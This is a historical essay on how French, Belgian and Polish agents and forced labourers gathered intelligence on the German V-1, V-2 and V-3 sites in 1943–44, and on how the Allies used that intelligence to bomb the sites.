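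Two men from the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, arrested the engineer in the dockyard on 21 February 1944. The next day his wife and a colleague burned his chart and other papers, and the Germans who searched the flat a day later found nothing important. They left his informants in the yard alone, so he evidently did not name them.

On the night of 1 September 1944 the Germans killed Stosskopf and 107 other members of Alliance at the Struthof concentration camp in Alsace. In the spring of 1945, while he was still missing, workers from the yard denounced him to a commission of inquiry as a collaborator. His family learned of his death a year after the killings.

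## The V-1 launching sites, autumn 1943: French firms and a planted draughtsman

The launching sites for the V-1 flying bomb are the best documented case of intelligence from a German building site in France. In autumn 1943 a small French network called Agir got one of its members a job as a draughtsman at Bois Carré, a wood near Yvrench in the Somme, where he copied the plans of a launching site. The plans were unusually valuable because the Germans were using the same design all along the Channel coast. Many of the network's reports survive in British files, some with dates and grades, so this case depends less on memoirs than the theft at Caen does.

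### One design for every site

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead of about 1,870 pounds. It took off from a sloping ramp pointed towards the target. *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, describes a German plan for ninety-six open-air sites in Picardy, Artois and Normandy. The unit that was to fire the bombs, Flakregiment 155 (W) under Colonel Max Wachtel, had sixteen firing batteries. Each could man four sites, so sixty-four ramps could fire at once.

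Every site needed a ramp, blast-proof buildings for storing and preparing the bombs, and a shelter for the firing crew. The storage buildings were long and narrow with a curve at one end. From the air they looked like skis lying on their sides, so the British called the installations ski sites.

The German General Staff had provisionally set the attack to begin on 15 December 1943. By October some 40,000 labourers were building or repairing sites in France, according to *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter of the official history of the Royal Air Force. A standard design suited the OT's growing reliance on French firms, because any competent contractor could put up the buildings from the same drawings. But it also meant that the drawings in one site office described all the other sites.

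At the beginning of November an agent reported to London that a single French construction firm was working for the Germans on eight sites in the Pas-de-Calais. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed all eight, according to *Operation Crossbow*, a page by Scotland's National Collection of Aerial Photography (NCAP). The interpreters recognised one standard design, hidden each time in a wood. If every contractor had worked on eight sites, a dozen firms would have built the whole system. A foreman who moved between his firm's sites could see that they were the same without looking at a plan.

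General Erich Heinemann, who commanded the V-weapons in France, was horrified to find civilian workers and French contractors at a launching site, according to Chemins de mémoire's *The guardian angel of the V1s*. By then the British had photographed dozens of ski sites.

### Hollard and the blue string

Michel Hollard, the founder of Agir, was an engineer who had left an armaments factory when it began to work for the Germans. He then took a job with a maker of car engines that ran on wood gas. According to The Independent's *Obituary* (1993), he could get a permit to travel towards the Swiss border because the charcoal used to make the gas came from eastern France. In 1941 he secretly crossed the border and offered his information to the British legation in Berne. The military attaché turned him away, but Hollard gave the names of English friends who could vouch for him, and a month later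 the SIS accepted him as an agent.

Agir had about 200 agents and informants at its height, many of them railwaymen. Hollard avoided radio, telephone and post, and carried the information to Switzerland himself on almost fifty journeys.

In the summer of 1943 Daudemard, a railway engineer in Rouen, told Hollard that unusual building sites had appeared across Upper Normandy. The timing fits the German schedule. British analysts later estimated that a ski site took 120 to 140 days to build, so work on a site due to be ready by 15 December had to begin between late July and mid-August.

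*The man who saved London* (Lichfield, 2003), a newspaper article, describes what Hollard did next. He went to Rouen dressed as a Protestant pastor, with a briefcase full of tracts on subjects such as Christian marriage. He told a local official that he was worried about the morals of the conscripted labourers, and the official gave him a list of the sites. He then changed into workman's clothes and walked into the site at Auffay, north of Rouen, pushing a wheelbarrow full of bricks. At the edge he found a wide strip of concrete and a blue string that ran from it into the distance. He noted the string's direction and later worked out in Paris that it pointed towards London.

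An ordinary compass would have been accurate enough to tell whether a ramp was aligned with London. The ski sites were some 130 to 140 miles from the city, a distance at which an error of one degree shifts the line by a little over two miles, and London's built-up area was more than twenty miles across. A single line could not prove much, since it also passed over Sussex and Surrey, but lines from ramps in different places met at London. The sites on the Cherbourg peninsula pointed at Bristol.

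Hollard's contact in Berne showed little interest in the building works, but London replied that Hollard should put all his energy into them.

Hollard described these scenes to the journalist George Martelli in the late 1950s, so the evidence for the pastor's disguise and the string is largely his own memory. There is better evidence for the orientation of the ramps. On 28 October 1943 London received a report of a concrete platform in the middle of Bois Carré, its centre axis "pointing directly to London". The British files include a report under 29 October, graded B3, that is probably the same one or another early report from Agir. The assessing officer found it quite plausible but could not judge whether it was technically right.

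### Comps and the drawings

Hollard could not stay long on a site by pushing a wheelbarrow. André Comps, a new member of Agir, took a job as a draughtsman at Bois Carré and could go back every day. According to Lichfield, the German engineer in charge kept a master plan in his overcoat and went to the latrine every morning with his newspaper. Comps copied the plan while the engineer was away.

Comps had to wait for his superior to leave, so his job evidently did not entitle him to see everything. But it put him in the room with paper, instruments and a good reason to be drawing. He copied the plan by hand and, like Brunet in Caen, left no missing document for the Germans to look for. Hollard took the copies to Switzerland, and they reached London during November. Six plans of the site survive among the papers of the Air Ministry scientist R. V. Jones.

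A report in the British files, dated 2 December, includes a sketch of a building marked R, which was to contain nothing magnetic. Gyroscopes kept the V-1 on course, but they gradually drifted, so the bomb also had a magnetic compass to correct them. The bomb was largely steel, which pulled the compass needle away from its true direction. Before a launch the crew therefore brought the bomb into building R, pointed it along its intended course and adjusted the compass to allow for the bomb's own magnetism. Steel rods in the walls would have spoiled the adjustment. The Germans called this building the Richthaus, roughly "aligning house", which probably explains the letter. From there the crew moved the bomb to the foot of the ramp, fuelled it and placed it on the rails.

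A builder would have noticed the instruction to leave steel out of the building, especially at a site where some of the other walls were eight to ten feet of reinforced concrete. The instruction also gave an analyst in London a clue to the weapon. Steel disturbs a compass, and an artillery shell doesn't carry one, so the building suggested a missile that steered itself after launch.

The drawing was also useful to the bomber crews. The non-magnetic building stood close to the ramp, and the pilots of low-flying Mosquitos tried to throw their bombs into it. The Mosquitos needed about 40 tons of bombs to put a site out of action, while the American Flying Fortresses, bombing from high altitude, needed 165 to 195 tons. Most of the difference must be due to the height of the attack, but a precise attack was worth attempting only because the Allies knew which building to hit.

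Agir survived only a few weeks after this. A double agent infiltrated the network, and on 5 February 1944 the Germans arrested Hollard and three of his senior agents in a café near the Gare du Nord in Paris. Interrogators repeatedly held Hollard under cold water until he almost drowned, but The Independent reports that he gave nothing away. He survived the concentration camp at Neuengamme. The Germans executed four members of his network, and seventeen died during deportation or from its effects.

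### From one site to ninety-six

Photographs of Bois Carré confirmed the agent's description. They showed a platform about thirty feet long and twelve feet wide, lined up on London, with three ski-shaped buildings and three rectangular ones. *CROSSBOW*, the American official account in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, dates the first photographs to 24 October. *The Flying Bomb* places them a few days after the late-October report. Both could be nearly right, because Hollard had already listed Bois Carré among six sites in September, and that list might have led to an earlier flight. In both accounts, an agent's report came before the photographs.

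The interpreters at Medmenham then searched their older photographs and found similar sites in pictures from as early as September. Nobody had recognised these sites at the time because they were less finished and the interpreters had not known what to look for.

On 17 November Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, wrote in a paper Churchill had requested on German long-range weapons that the ski sites "have been discovered only very recently as the result of agents' reports". The table combines his figures with other dated counts from the British files, NCAP and the American account.

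| Date in 1943 | Sites identified on photographs | Sites reported by agents |
|---|---|---|
| September | Some photographed but not recognised | 6 named by Hollard |
| Start of November | 1 | 8 attributed to one French firm |
| 12 November | 21 | – |
| 17 November | Nearly 30 | Up to 70 or 80 |
| 24 November | 38 | – |
| About 10 December | 64 | – |
| 13 December | – | 26 similar sites in one region |
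| 19 December | 75 | – |
| Final count | 96 | – |

In mid-November agents had reported more than twice as many sites as the interpreters had found. It is not quite clear whether Cripps's figure of seventy or eighty sites included the thirty in the photographs. The true number was 96, so the agents were fairly close either way. They gave only approximate locations, and two people could easily report the same wood under the names of different villages. The photographs removed such duplicates and gave the bombers exact positions. *Flying Bombs and Rockets* puts the number identified by the end of November at 79, which is hard to reconcile with the dated counts and probably belongs to a later week.

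The 26 similar sites appear in an agent's report of 13 December. Somebody with access to one site had evidently learned how many others like it were being built in the region. The Germans could have prevented this by letting each person know only what his own task required, but that would have been difficult when one contractor had several of the sites and they all used the same plans.

The interpreters used Bois Carré as the pattern for the other sites. Once they knew which buildings a complete site had, they could judge how far work had progressed elsewhere. According to NCAP, they devised a points system and put a site on the target list when it was 70 per cent built. British intelligence also used an agent's report from Bois Carré for some of the sketches in a paper of 26 December. A courier had left for Washington on 23 December with sketches of a ski site. In January the American air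 force began building copies of whole sites in the pine woods of Florida to test different ways of bombing them.

Comps's drawings were only partly responsible for this. Medmenham's staff had already found about two thirds of the ski sites, mainly from the shape of the buildings, when they received the complete series of agents' reports on the V-weapons on 12 December. They had learned where to start looking from the agents' earlier reports, and the drawings mostly helped to explain what they had found.

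### Which weapon?

In the second half of November the British knew the position and layout of many sites and the direction of their ramps, but not which weapon would be launched from them. An intelligence report of 24 November still forecast an attack with a long-range weapon that was "probably a large rocket".

For months the British had been watching a German signals regiment that specialised in radar. In October and November they learned that one of its companies was tracking flying bombs launched from Peenemünde and from the nearby area where Wachtel's regiment was training. On 28 November a Mosquito crew sent to photograph Berlin found it covered by cloud and photographed the Baltic airfields instead. Interpreters saw buildings like those at Bois Carré and, on a ramp at Peenemünde, an aircraft with a wingspan of only about twenty feet. From this evidence, British intelligence had concluded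 by 4 December that the ski sites were for the flying bomb.

A labourer or draughtsman at Bois Carré could hardly have established this. He might repeat a rumour about a secret weapon, but his site was still a set of half-finished buildings, and at the end of September the factory was delivering only about two bombs a day, barely enough for the Baltic trials. Jeannie Rousseau, a young woman who worked for the Alliance network, learned from German officers in August that Wachtel's regiment would come to France with 108 "catapults". She could report the unit and the number, but she was not on the building sites and could not show where the ramps would be.

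Of the people on the ground, railwaymen came closest to connecting the sites with the V-1, because they could see what was arriving for the sites and the men pouring the concrete could not. Someone at Auffay station told Hollard about a delivery of packing cases, and he got into the shed where they were stored and measured the parts of a V-1. His sketch closely resembled a Danish officer's sketch of a bomb that had come down on Bornholm in August. Lichfield places the visit about a week after the plans of Bois Carré reached the British, so it may have come too late to influence the conclusion of 4 December.

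### What the bombing achieved

British and American aircraft began attacking the ski sites on 5 December. On Christmas Eve 672 Flying Fortresses bombed 24 of them, and by the end of the month 52 sites had received 3,216 tons of bombs. The British believed they had destroyed or seriously damaged about 21. Captured German records later showed that the bombing had destroyed seven.

The attacks still had a serious effect. On 7 January 1944 the keeper of Wachtel's war diary wrote that two more weeks of bombing at the same rate would end any hope of using the original sites. Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the air defence of Great Britain, stated in his despatch in The Gazette that most of the sites were unfit for use by the end of April. On 10 June the Allies counted 83 of the 96 as heavily damaged. Battlefields WW2's *v1 launch site bois carre*, a page on an enthusiast's website, notes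 that Bois Carré never fired a bomb.

HyperWar Foundation's *Summary of Anglo-American Air Effort*, an online copy of an appendix to the British official history, lists the Allied bombing totals for 5 December 1943 to 12 June 1944. Of the 31,619 tons dropped on suspected V-weapon sites in northern France, 23,196 fell on ski sites and most of the rest fell on the large bunkers. The Allies lost 154 aircraft and 771 airmen in these operations.

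Almost 20,000 of the 23,196 tons of bombs fell after 1 January. By early January, however, the Germans had decided to replace the ski sites with simpler, better hidden "modified sites", and were continuing work on the old ones only as a decoy. Some Allied commanders already suspected a trick. In February the American general Carl Spaatz was still not convinced that the whole system was more than a feint. A British report of 22 January had ruled out dummy buildings based on what agents had seen. The agents were right that the concrete was real, but they could not know that the Germans no longer meant to use it.

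The raids after January were wasteful but probably not useless. *The Flying Bomb* points out that Heinemann could have gone back to the ski sites if the Allies had left them alone. The ski sites had larger stores than the modified sites and were designed for a higher rate of fire.

### Did Hollard save London?

Lieutenant-General Brian Horrocks, who introduced Martelli's biography of Hollard in 1960, called him "literally the man who saved London". Lichfield repeats the phrase and says the Germans had intended to launch up to 300 flying bombs a day for eight months. The attack that began on the night of 12 June 1944 was far smaller and started six months late.

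Firing 300 bombs a day would have required about 9,000 a month. In November 1943 Hitler's headquarters told Wachtel that he could expect no more than 1,500 a month until June 1944, and even then only 5,000. A wartime intelligence report, an extract of which is on History Commons, estimated that a hundred ski sites could deliver the equivalent of a 2,000-ton air raid in less than a day. Going by the weight of the warheads, that would have taken about 2,400 flying bombs, or more than six weeks of the promised production, so the supply of bombs would have limited the attack even if all the sites had been complete and undamaged.

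The V-1 was not ready in December either. It still had faults in its steering and launching equipment, and Heinemann estimated that winter that it might be ready in May or June. Much of the six months' delay would therefore probably have happened without any bombing. The Army Air Forces in World War II notes that most Allied studies credited the bombing with a delay of six months, but it prefers the US Strategic Bombing Survey's more cautious estimate of three to four months. Even that may be too high if the weapon was not ready until late spring, though the book also cites evidence that there were enough bombs several months before the first launch.

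Lichfield also quotes Eisenhower, who thought a full-scale V-1 attack could have ended the plans for D-Day if the Germans had perfected their weapons six months earlier. Whether they could have done so depended more on their engineers and factories than on Hollard.

Other agents besides Hollard also reported sites, including the eight that belonged to one French firm. The ski buildings were nearly 300 feet long and the Germans made little effort to camouflage them, so the interpreters would probably have noticed them eventually without his help. Some had already been photographed in September. Without the agents, the discovery might have come a month or two later, still months before Wachtel had enough reliable bombs for a large attack.

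The Independent was more careful in its 1993 obituary, which credited Hollard with helping to save London from the worst of the bombardment. The evidence supports this claim if "the worst" means a heavier attack from the ski sites in the spring or early summer of 1944. Agir's reports helped the Allies find these sites early and bomb them before the Germans had enough flying bombs to launch from there.

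## Watten, Wizernes and Mimoyecques: workers who could report a site but not its purpose

In the same region as many of the ski sites, the Germans started a handful of huge concrete works for their new weapons. An agent reported "enormous trenches" at Watten in early April 1943, within weeks of the first digging. But Colonel Terence Sanders, who inspected the captured sites for the government, wrote that their purpose had remained unknown to the British throughout the reconnaissance and the bombing.

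| Site | Cover name | Intended use | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten | Power Station North-West | Storing, fuelling and launching V-2s; after August 1943, making liquid oxygen | French conscripts, Belgians, Dutch, Poles, Czechs, Spaniards and Soviet prisoners of war, with German specialists |
| Wizernes | Gravel Works North-West | Storing, fuelling and launching V-2s | About 60 per cent German; also French conscripts and Soviet prisoners of war |
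| Mimoyecques | Meadow | Firing the V-3 at London | Mostly German engineers and miners; also Soviet prisoners of war |

The German army wanted to fire the V-2 from mobile launchers, which were hard to hit, but Hitler preferred bunkers. The one at Watten, in a forest near Saint-Omer, was to hold 108 rockets and launch up to 36 a day. It was to have its own liquid oxygen plant, because the rocket used a great deal of oxygen and the liquid evaporated on the way from a distant factory. When bombing wrecked this plan, the Germans chose a chalk quarry at Wizernes, 12 kilometres to the south. There they cast a concrete dome 71 metres across on the hilltop and dug out the rocket base underneath it. At Mimoyecques, nearer the coast, they drove sloping shafts into a hill for the barrels of the V-3. Each barrel was to be 127 metres long and permanently aimed at London.

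More than 35,000 foreign workers passed through the two camps at Watten. Up to three men escaped every day with outside help, and the commandant is said to have complained that a sack of fleas would have been easier to guard.

### What a man pouring concrete could tell

A labourer at Watten could measure trenches and walls as easily as one on a coastal battery, and he could name the nearest village. He could tell how fast the work was going from the barges that brought sand and cement up the canal, and from a second look a week later. This information helped the Allies find the site and decide when to attack it.

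Workers could not tell from the structure what the building was for, because the Organisation Todt used much the same shell for different purposes. Albert Speer had ordered a roof five metres thick for the rocket bunkers, whose design resembled that of the submarine pens. The thickness showed only that the Germans considered the contents important. The oxygen compressors and the 18-metre-high doors would have been better clues, but they came late in the work, and Watten was about 35 per cent complete when the Americans first bombed it.

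A draughtsman might have seen the doors on a plan, but to work out their purpose, someone in London would have had to know that the V-2 was 14 metres tall and left the building upright. In the summer of 1943 the British were still arguing about the rocket's size, and Bell records that Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, suspected that the whole rocket story was a deception.

The cover name at Watten was also well chosen. Local people were sure that the Germans were building a power station, according to *Kraftwerk Nordwest KNW*, a page on an enthusiast's website about the V-2, and even the resistance does not seem to have known otherwise. A high-voltage line ran nearby, so the story matched what a worker could see.

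Even an accurate measurement could mislead. At the ski sites, the target could be inferred from the direction of the ramp. At Wizernes, an analyst found that part of the complex pointed to within half a degree of New York, which alarmed the Allies. But the V-2 took off vertically, so the direction of a tunnel did not indicate where the rocket would go.

The Germans also hid the purpose of some sites from their own people. Livesey's *Wasserwerk Siracourt* states that the designers and builders of a group of bunkers connected with the V-1, including one at Siracourt, never learned what they were for. He argues that nobody could have launched a V-1 from inside, because the crew had to adjust each bomb's compass away from steel and such a bunker contained about 5,000 tons of it. If he is right, the secrecy led the Germans to build bunkers that were unfit for their purpose. However, he gives no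 evidence for what the designers knew, and he is careless elsewhere. He blames the raids on these bunkers for aircraft losses that the official figures give for all the V-weapon sites in northern France.

The best evidence that a structure could reveal little about its purpose is that Sanders's team misjudged Watten even after the Germans had left. A labourer who had seen one corner of the site in 1943 could hardly have done better. The team had free access to everything except the flooded basement. They found large aluminium tanks and concluded that the Germans had meant to make hydrogen peroxide there. They ruled out liquid oxygen, which the Germans had in fact planned to make, and decided that the site had no offensive role.

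### Concrete platforms behind Dunkirk

Bell prints, in the original French, a report from September 1943 that shows what an analyst often had to work with. A source called WACE, in a Belgian organisation known as QQ, passed on the account of a Belgian who had come back from northern France. The man said that there were vast concrete platforms behind Dunkirk, with shelters underneath, and that the platforms would soon receive guns to bombard London. The information is dated 2 September and the SIS paper 17 October. The report was graded B3, meaning that the source was usually reliable and the information possibly true.

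The report does not say whether the man had worked on the platforms. He could have been a labourer going home, a driver or somebody visiting relatives. The B presumably referred to WACE, since the SIS is unlikely to have had a record of an unnamed traveller.

The report also describes the platforms and shelters in the indicative, as facts, but the guns in the conditional, which French writers use for claims they cannot vouch for. Whoever wrote it had therefore already separated what someone had seen from hearsay about the site's purpose, a distinction that a quick translation could easily lose.

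The man was right about London and that the Germans were building on a large scale inland from that coast. He was mostly wrong about the guns, because nearly all the new sites were for flying bombs or rockets. The exception was Mimoyecques, but it lies behind Calais rather than Dunkirk, and at the start of September the Germans were only beginning to lay railway track there. He had probably picked up a rumour that happened to fit a place he had not seen.

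It is not clear what he did see. Watten is the nearest of the three large works to Dunkirk, about 25 kilometres away, but a man who had left it after the raid of 27 August would surely have mentioned the bombs. He may have seen ordinary coastal batteries, and local people may have added London to the story.

An analyst could begin by checking the range. London is about 110 miles from Dunkirk, and the German gun that shelled Paris in 1918 had reached about 80. Either the rumour was wrong or the Germans had a new kind of gun, and the report did not show which. "Behind Dunkirk" was too vague to direct an aircraft to, but the analyst could look through existing photographs of the area and ask WACE for the name of a village. The report was more useful alongside others, because if several unconnected people described new concrete inland and mentioned London, the pattern deserved attention even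 if they were all wrong about the weapon.

### The gun nobody recognised

At Mimoyecques an agent came much closer to the truth. He told the SIS that the Germans were going to build a concrete chamber near one of the tunnels and install a tube 40 to 50 metres long, which he called a "rocket launching cannon". He was wrong about the length and the rocket, but the V-3 did have a long tube fixed in a hillside.

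The British nevertheless took the report as evidence of a rocket site, because they believed at the time that the V-2 had to be fired from some kind of tube. Nobody in London knew that the Germans were developing the V-3.

In March 1944 the British Chiefs of Staff discussed how little they knew about Mimoyecques. R. V. Jones told them that hardly any information was getting out because most of the workers were German. Duncan Sandys, the junior minister who had led the British inquiry into German long-range weapons, proposed kidnapping a German technician. The Chiefs of Staff agreed, but nobody carried out the plan.

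Jones's explanation fits the contrast with the ski sites, where French firms did much of the building and a great deal leaked. It doesn't explain Watten, where thousands of foreigners worked but the purpose still stayed secret. Foreign labour made it much easier to learn that a site existed and how it was growing, but to learn its purpose the British needed someone like the technician Sandys wanted to kidnap.

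Someone who did bring such information might not be believed. Late in 1943 a Belgian, Jacques de Duve, told MI5, the British security service, about a rocket production site at Saint-Omer. The site was connected with rockets, though it was not for producing them. MI5 did not believe him and interned him for the rest of the war.

The Allies bombed Mimoyecques without knowing what it was for. They attacked it seventeen times between November 1943 and 6 July 1944, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. Bell notes that it became clear only afterwards that the site was for the V-3. In 1943 Cherwell had admitted that he had little idea what the large structures were, but he argued that they were worth destroying if they were worth so much trouble to the Germans.

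This worked fairly well. The first raids on Mimoyecques cost the Germans about a month, and they gave up the western half of the site. But not knowing what a site was for made it harder to decide when to start bombing it and when to stop. In August 1943 the British Chiefs of Staff objected to a proposed raid on Watten because the Air Staff thought the site had nothing to do with rockets and might be a protected operations room. At Mimoyecques, the gun's shells were supposed to leave the barrel at about 1,500 metres per second, but they tumbled at anything above 1,000 and fell far short. The British did not know there was a gun, so they could not take this into account. On 27 August 1944, after the Germans had stopped work, 226 British aircraft bombed the hill again.

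### The raid of 27 August 1943

The raid on Watten was the first American attack on a V-weapon site. The American Air Museum lists 224 Flying Fortresses sent in two groups, of which 187 bombed the target and four failed to return. They dropped about 370 bombs of 2,000 pounds each. *Kraftwerk Nordwest KNW* gives the time of the bombing as 18:46 to 19:41.

The planners seem to have timed the attack partly on the advice of Sir Malcolm McAlpine, the chairman of a British construction company, who had told them to attack while the concrete was still setting. By some accounts, they chose the hour to spare the workers. According to Weapons and Warfare, resistance reports gave 18:30 as the time of a shift change, when the site would be empty. But the work was behind schedule, and the OT's contractors had kept the day shift on to catch up.

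The page cites no planning document for this, and it also says that the first bombers arrived "as scheduled" at 18:45. The two times are compatible if the planners allowed the men a quarter of an hour to leave. The idea is plausible because shift times are the kind of detail a worker could report, but they could change in an afternoon, long before a network could send a correction.

Even on a normal day the plan could not have protected everyone. The site worked round the clock in two shifts of 3,000 to 4,000 men, so one shift was due as the other left, and the bombing lasted 55 minutes. The camps were only about two kilometres away. According to the same account, only five bombs hit the target and the rest fell in the forest and on nearby farmland, so men on the road were also in danger.

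The number of dead is uncertain. The earliest evidence is a message from the Belgian network Service Clarence, based on information of 3 September, a week after the raid of 27 August. Bell prints it as saying that "plusieurs certaines" of forced workers were killed, which makes no sense in French and must be a slip for "plusieurs centaines", several hundred. Weapons and Warfare also gives the number as hundreds, but quotes a Dutch prisoner, Luc Vandevelde, who put the dead at more than 1,500 after three attacks by over 320 bombers. His number of aircraft matches the records of the three raids of August and September almost exactly, which suggests that someone added it later. A prisoner was in no position to count the dead of a whole site, so several hundred is the safer figure for the raid of 27 August.

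OT engineers wrote off the northern part of the bunker that autumn because of the damage, which the website plays down. The Germans abandoned the plan to launch rockets from Watten and finished the southern part as an oxygen factory. The bombers returned repeatedly over the following year.

### Bombs on the workers

Agents' reports had helped to bring the bombers to Watten, and the bombs killed the sort of people on whom such reports depended, as they had at Peenemünde ten days earlier. A worker who described a bunker to a friend in a network put the other men on his shift at risk, and most of them had no say. But the finished bunker was meant to fire dozens of rockets a day at a city of millions. The OT was also killing workers. Men who fell ill at Watten could expect the Germans to leave them to die or send them back to a concentration camp. The raids gave some workers a chance to escape,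 because the guards ran for shelter. The father of the scholar Jim Aulich got away from Watten in this way.

The passage Bell quotes from Service Clarence's message to London first lists what the bombs had hit, including fuel stores, workshops and a power station under construction, and then reports the deaths without comment or any request to stop the bombing. The network went on reporting on the repairs, and its members must have known that this could bring the bombers back. They may have thought the deaths justified, or they may have left that judgement to London.

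The attempt to bomb between shifts is the only sign that Allied planners took the workers into account. Weapons and Warfare notes that the forced labourers are missing from both Allied and French accounts of the campaign. At Wizernes, the labourers had to keep working under air attack until the Germans abandoned the site in July 1944. On 6 July, bombs designed to explode deep underground collapsed the tunnels at Mimoyecques and buried about 300 Germans and forced labourers alive.

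## Peenemünde and the Mittelwerk: foreign workers, then camp prisoners

The German army developed the V-2 at Peenemünde, on the Baltic island of Usedom, and foreign workers built much of the site. The first concentration-camp prisoners arrived there in June 1943 to work on rocket production. After a British raid that August, the Germans moved production to the Mittelwerk, an underground factory in the Harz mountains in central Germany, where they again used camp prisoners. The programme's managers had already written that they preferred prisoners to foreign workers, partly for reasons of secrecy.

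### Foreign builders on a secret island

The Germans recognised early that foreigners were a security risk at Peenemünde, but they could not build fast enough without them. *Engineering Consent* (Petersen, 2005), a dissertation on the rocket programme, shows that they often put the need for workers ahead of security. The first foreigners were Czech contractors, whom the army sent away when war broke out. Up to 1,000 Polish forced labourers arrived in 1940 and worked beside about 4,800 German builders. That July the high command of the armed forces banned foreign labourers from top-secret sites. Heinrich Lübke, who oversaw the construction, promised to do everything he could to keep the Poles, and 630 of them were still there in December. Nearly 1,000 Italians came in 1941, Frenchmen in early 1942 and Soviet prisoners of war later that year. By April 1943 more than 3,000 foreign workers and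 prisoners of war were living on the island.

The army kept foreign workers away from the rockets, and until 1943 they worked only on construction. That February the authorities still refused to let Arthur Rudolph, who ran the production plant, use Soviet prisoners in the assembly hall. A foreign labourer could therefore learn the layout of the roads, the railway and the larger buildings, but he had little chance of seeing a drawing.

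The camp at Trassenheide, south of the German employees' housing estate, had closely packed wooden huts behind barbed wire and a single gate. Porta Polonica's *Peenemünde*, an article on a website about the history of Poles in Germany, adds that several barriers controlled movement on and off the island and that the Germans constantly watched the forced labourers at work.

These barriers had a weakness, because some foreign workers went home on leave. Over 300 Dutchmen reportedly found Peenemünde so bad that they did not come back from their Christmas holiday at the start of 1943, four months after they arrived. The number comes from a statement in an East German file, so it may be wrong. But even if only a fraction of that number stayed away, there would have been dozens of men in the occupied Netherlands who knew the site and had no wish to protect it.

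People with no access to the site also noticed the tests. Henryk Skoczylas, a Pole who worked for a farmer near the resort of Zinnowitz, remembered strange small aircraft shooting into the sky above Peenemünde. These were presumably V-1s, which the Luftwaffe was testing on its own part of the site.

Some Polish and Dutch workers formed a resistance group with Carl Lampert, an Austrian priest, and Johannes ter Morsche, a Dutch communist who lived in Zinnowitz. In Porta Polonica's account, the workers were the ones receiving information, as the two men told them what forbidden radio stations were reporting from the front. Somebody denounced the group, and in October 1943 the Germans charged its members with high treason. Many received death sentences.

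### What individual workers passed on

Léon-Henri Roth was a twenty-year-old Luxembourger whom the Germans had exiled to Peenemünde after catching him starting a resistance cell. *Leon Henri Roth*, an online reference entry, quotes Allan Williams's book *Operation Crossbow* (2013) on what he did there. Roth got letters through to his father, who belonged to a Belgian network, and compared the sound of the rocket tests to a squadron flying at low altitude. He could hear this without getting near a rocket. The noise suggested a very powerful engine, but an analyst could not tell from it how far the weapon would fly or how much explosive it carried.

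The Germans were careless to send a known resister to one of their most secret sites. They may have relied on the island's isolation, but that gave little protection if a man could still write to his family. In 1945, before the war ended, American troops killed Roth when they fired on the German military car in which he was escaping with two Frenchmen.

By some accounts, a sketch from Luxembourg also reached R. V. Jones in June 1943. Bell describes a report from foreign labourers at Peenemünde that the SIS had received by 30 March, so Williams's date of early June for the first such reports is too late.

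The Polish Home Army, the main underground army in occupied Poland, collected reports on Peenemünde from several people. Around the new year of 1943, Antoni Kocjan, an engineer who headed its air intelligence, heard from a Polish forced labourer whom the Germans had taken to Königsberg. Crews for the rocket launching sites trained there, according to Porta Polonica. The man reported experiments with a new weapon on an island near Stettin and thought the Germans meant to destroy London with it. His information was second-hand, probably picked up from the crews, but he was right about the target and roughly right about the place.

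Bell's account of the photographs does not support Porta Polonica's further claim that the British sent an aircraft, which confirmed the information. Aircraft flew over Peenemünde on 19 January and 1 March 1943, and the interpreters found nothing to confirm a rocket programme. The photographs may have confirmed only that there was a large installation on the island.

Some popular accounts also credit two Poles at the Trassenheide camp with passing maps and reports to the Home Army. This is plausible, because men who lived on the island and moved around it for work could map it better than any outsider.

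The Home Army also sent its own agent, Jan Szreder, an engineer code-named "Furman", who went to the area in 1943 as a volunteer worker. The German employment office gave him a job as a driver in Swinemünde, at the other end of Usedom, and he delivered food from there to the military centre. The research centre was closed to civilians. Like André Comps at Bois Carré, Szreder took the job to spy, but he had no access to drawings and had to rely on what he saw and overheard on his rounds.

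Szreder still learned a good deal about the prison and labour camps. He also overheard Germans talking about "air torpedoes" that looked like small aircraft and took off from special launching pads. This was a fair description of the V-1, and it could have been very useful in the summer of 1943, when the British were only beginning to realise that the Germans had two different long-range weapons. Porta Polonica does not give the month, so Szreder's report may have come too late for that.

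Roman Träger, whom Polish accounts often mention beside these men, was a soldier in the German army stationed near the test site, not a worker. His father Augustin, an Austrian who lived in Bromberg and worked with the Polish resistance, persuaded him to report to the Home Army. His leaks therefore did not result from the use of foreign labour.

### What persuaded London

The SIS received the workers' report of 30 March through a source it rated first class. The workers described experiments with rockets carrying up to 250 kilograms of explosive, and said that one test in sixteen had succeeded. They also said that Hermann Göring inspected the installation regularly. They wrongly said that the inventor was a French engineer and that the whole installation was underground, when the main buildings stood above ground. The report thus mixed eyewitness observations with rumours from the camp or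 the building site.

The British had other accounts to compare it with. Aage Andreasen, a Danish engineer, had overheard a conversation about a rocket, and Captain Herbert Cleff, a captured German tank expert, spoke about one to a stool pigeon in a bugged room. The table compares their figures with the workers' and with those in two British papers of June 1943. Most of the figures are in Bell's thesis.

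| Source | Length | Diameter | Total weight | Explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at Peenemünde | 15–18 m | 4–5 m | – | Up to 250 kg |
| Andreasen | – | – | – | 5 tons |
| Cleff | – | – | 120 tons | 60–80 tons |
| Jones, 26 June | 11.6 m | 1.8–2.1 m | 40–80 tons | – |
| Sandys, 28 June | 11.6 m | 2.1 m | 60–80 tons | 2–8 tons |
| V-2 as used | 14 m | 1.65 m | About 13 tons | 750 kg |

The workers estimated the amount of explosive at a third of the true figure. Andreasen and Cleff were further off, with figures almost seven times and at least eighty times too high. The workers' least accurate figure was the diameter. They may have meant the width across the tail fins, which was about 3.6 metres.

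The British experts got the weight so wrong largely because they assumed that the rocket burned solid fuel. Peenemünde had its own liquid oxygen plant, and a builder who had worked on it could have given them reason to doubt that assumption, but only if he knew what the plant made and somebody asked him.

On 25 April the Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee, which assessed intelligence for the Chiefs of Staff, judged the workers' report the most convincing of those it had seen, but did not think the report necessarily pointed to a long-range rocket. It suspected that Andreasen had exaggerated considerably and noted that all three of his reports were based on the same overheard conversation.

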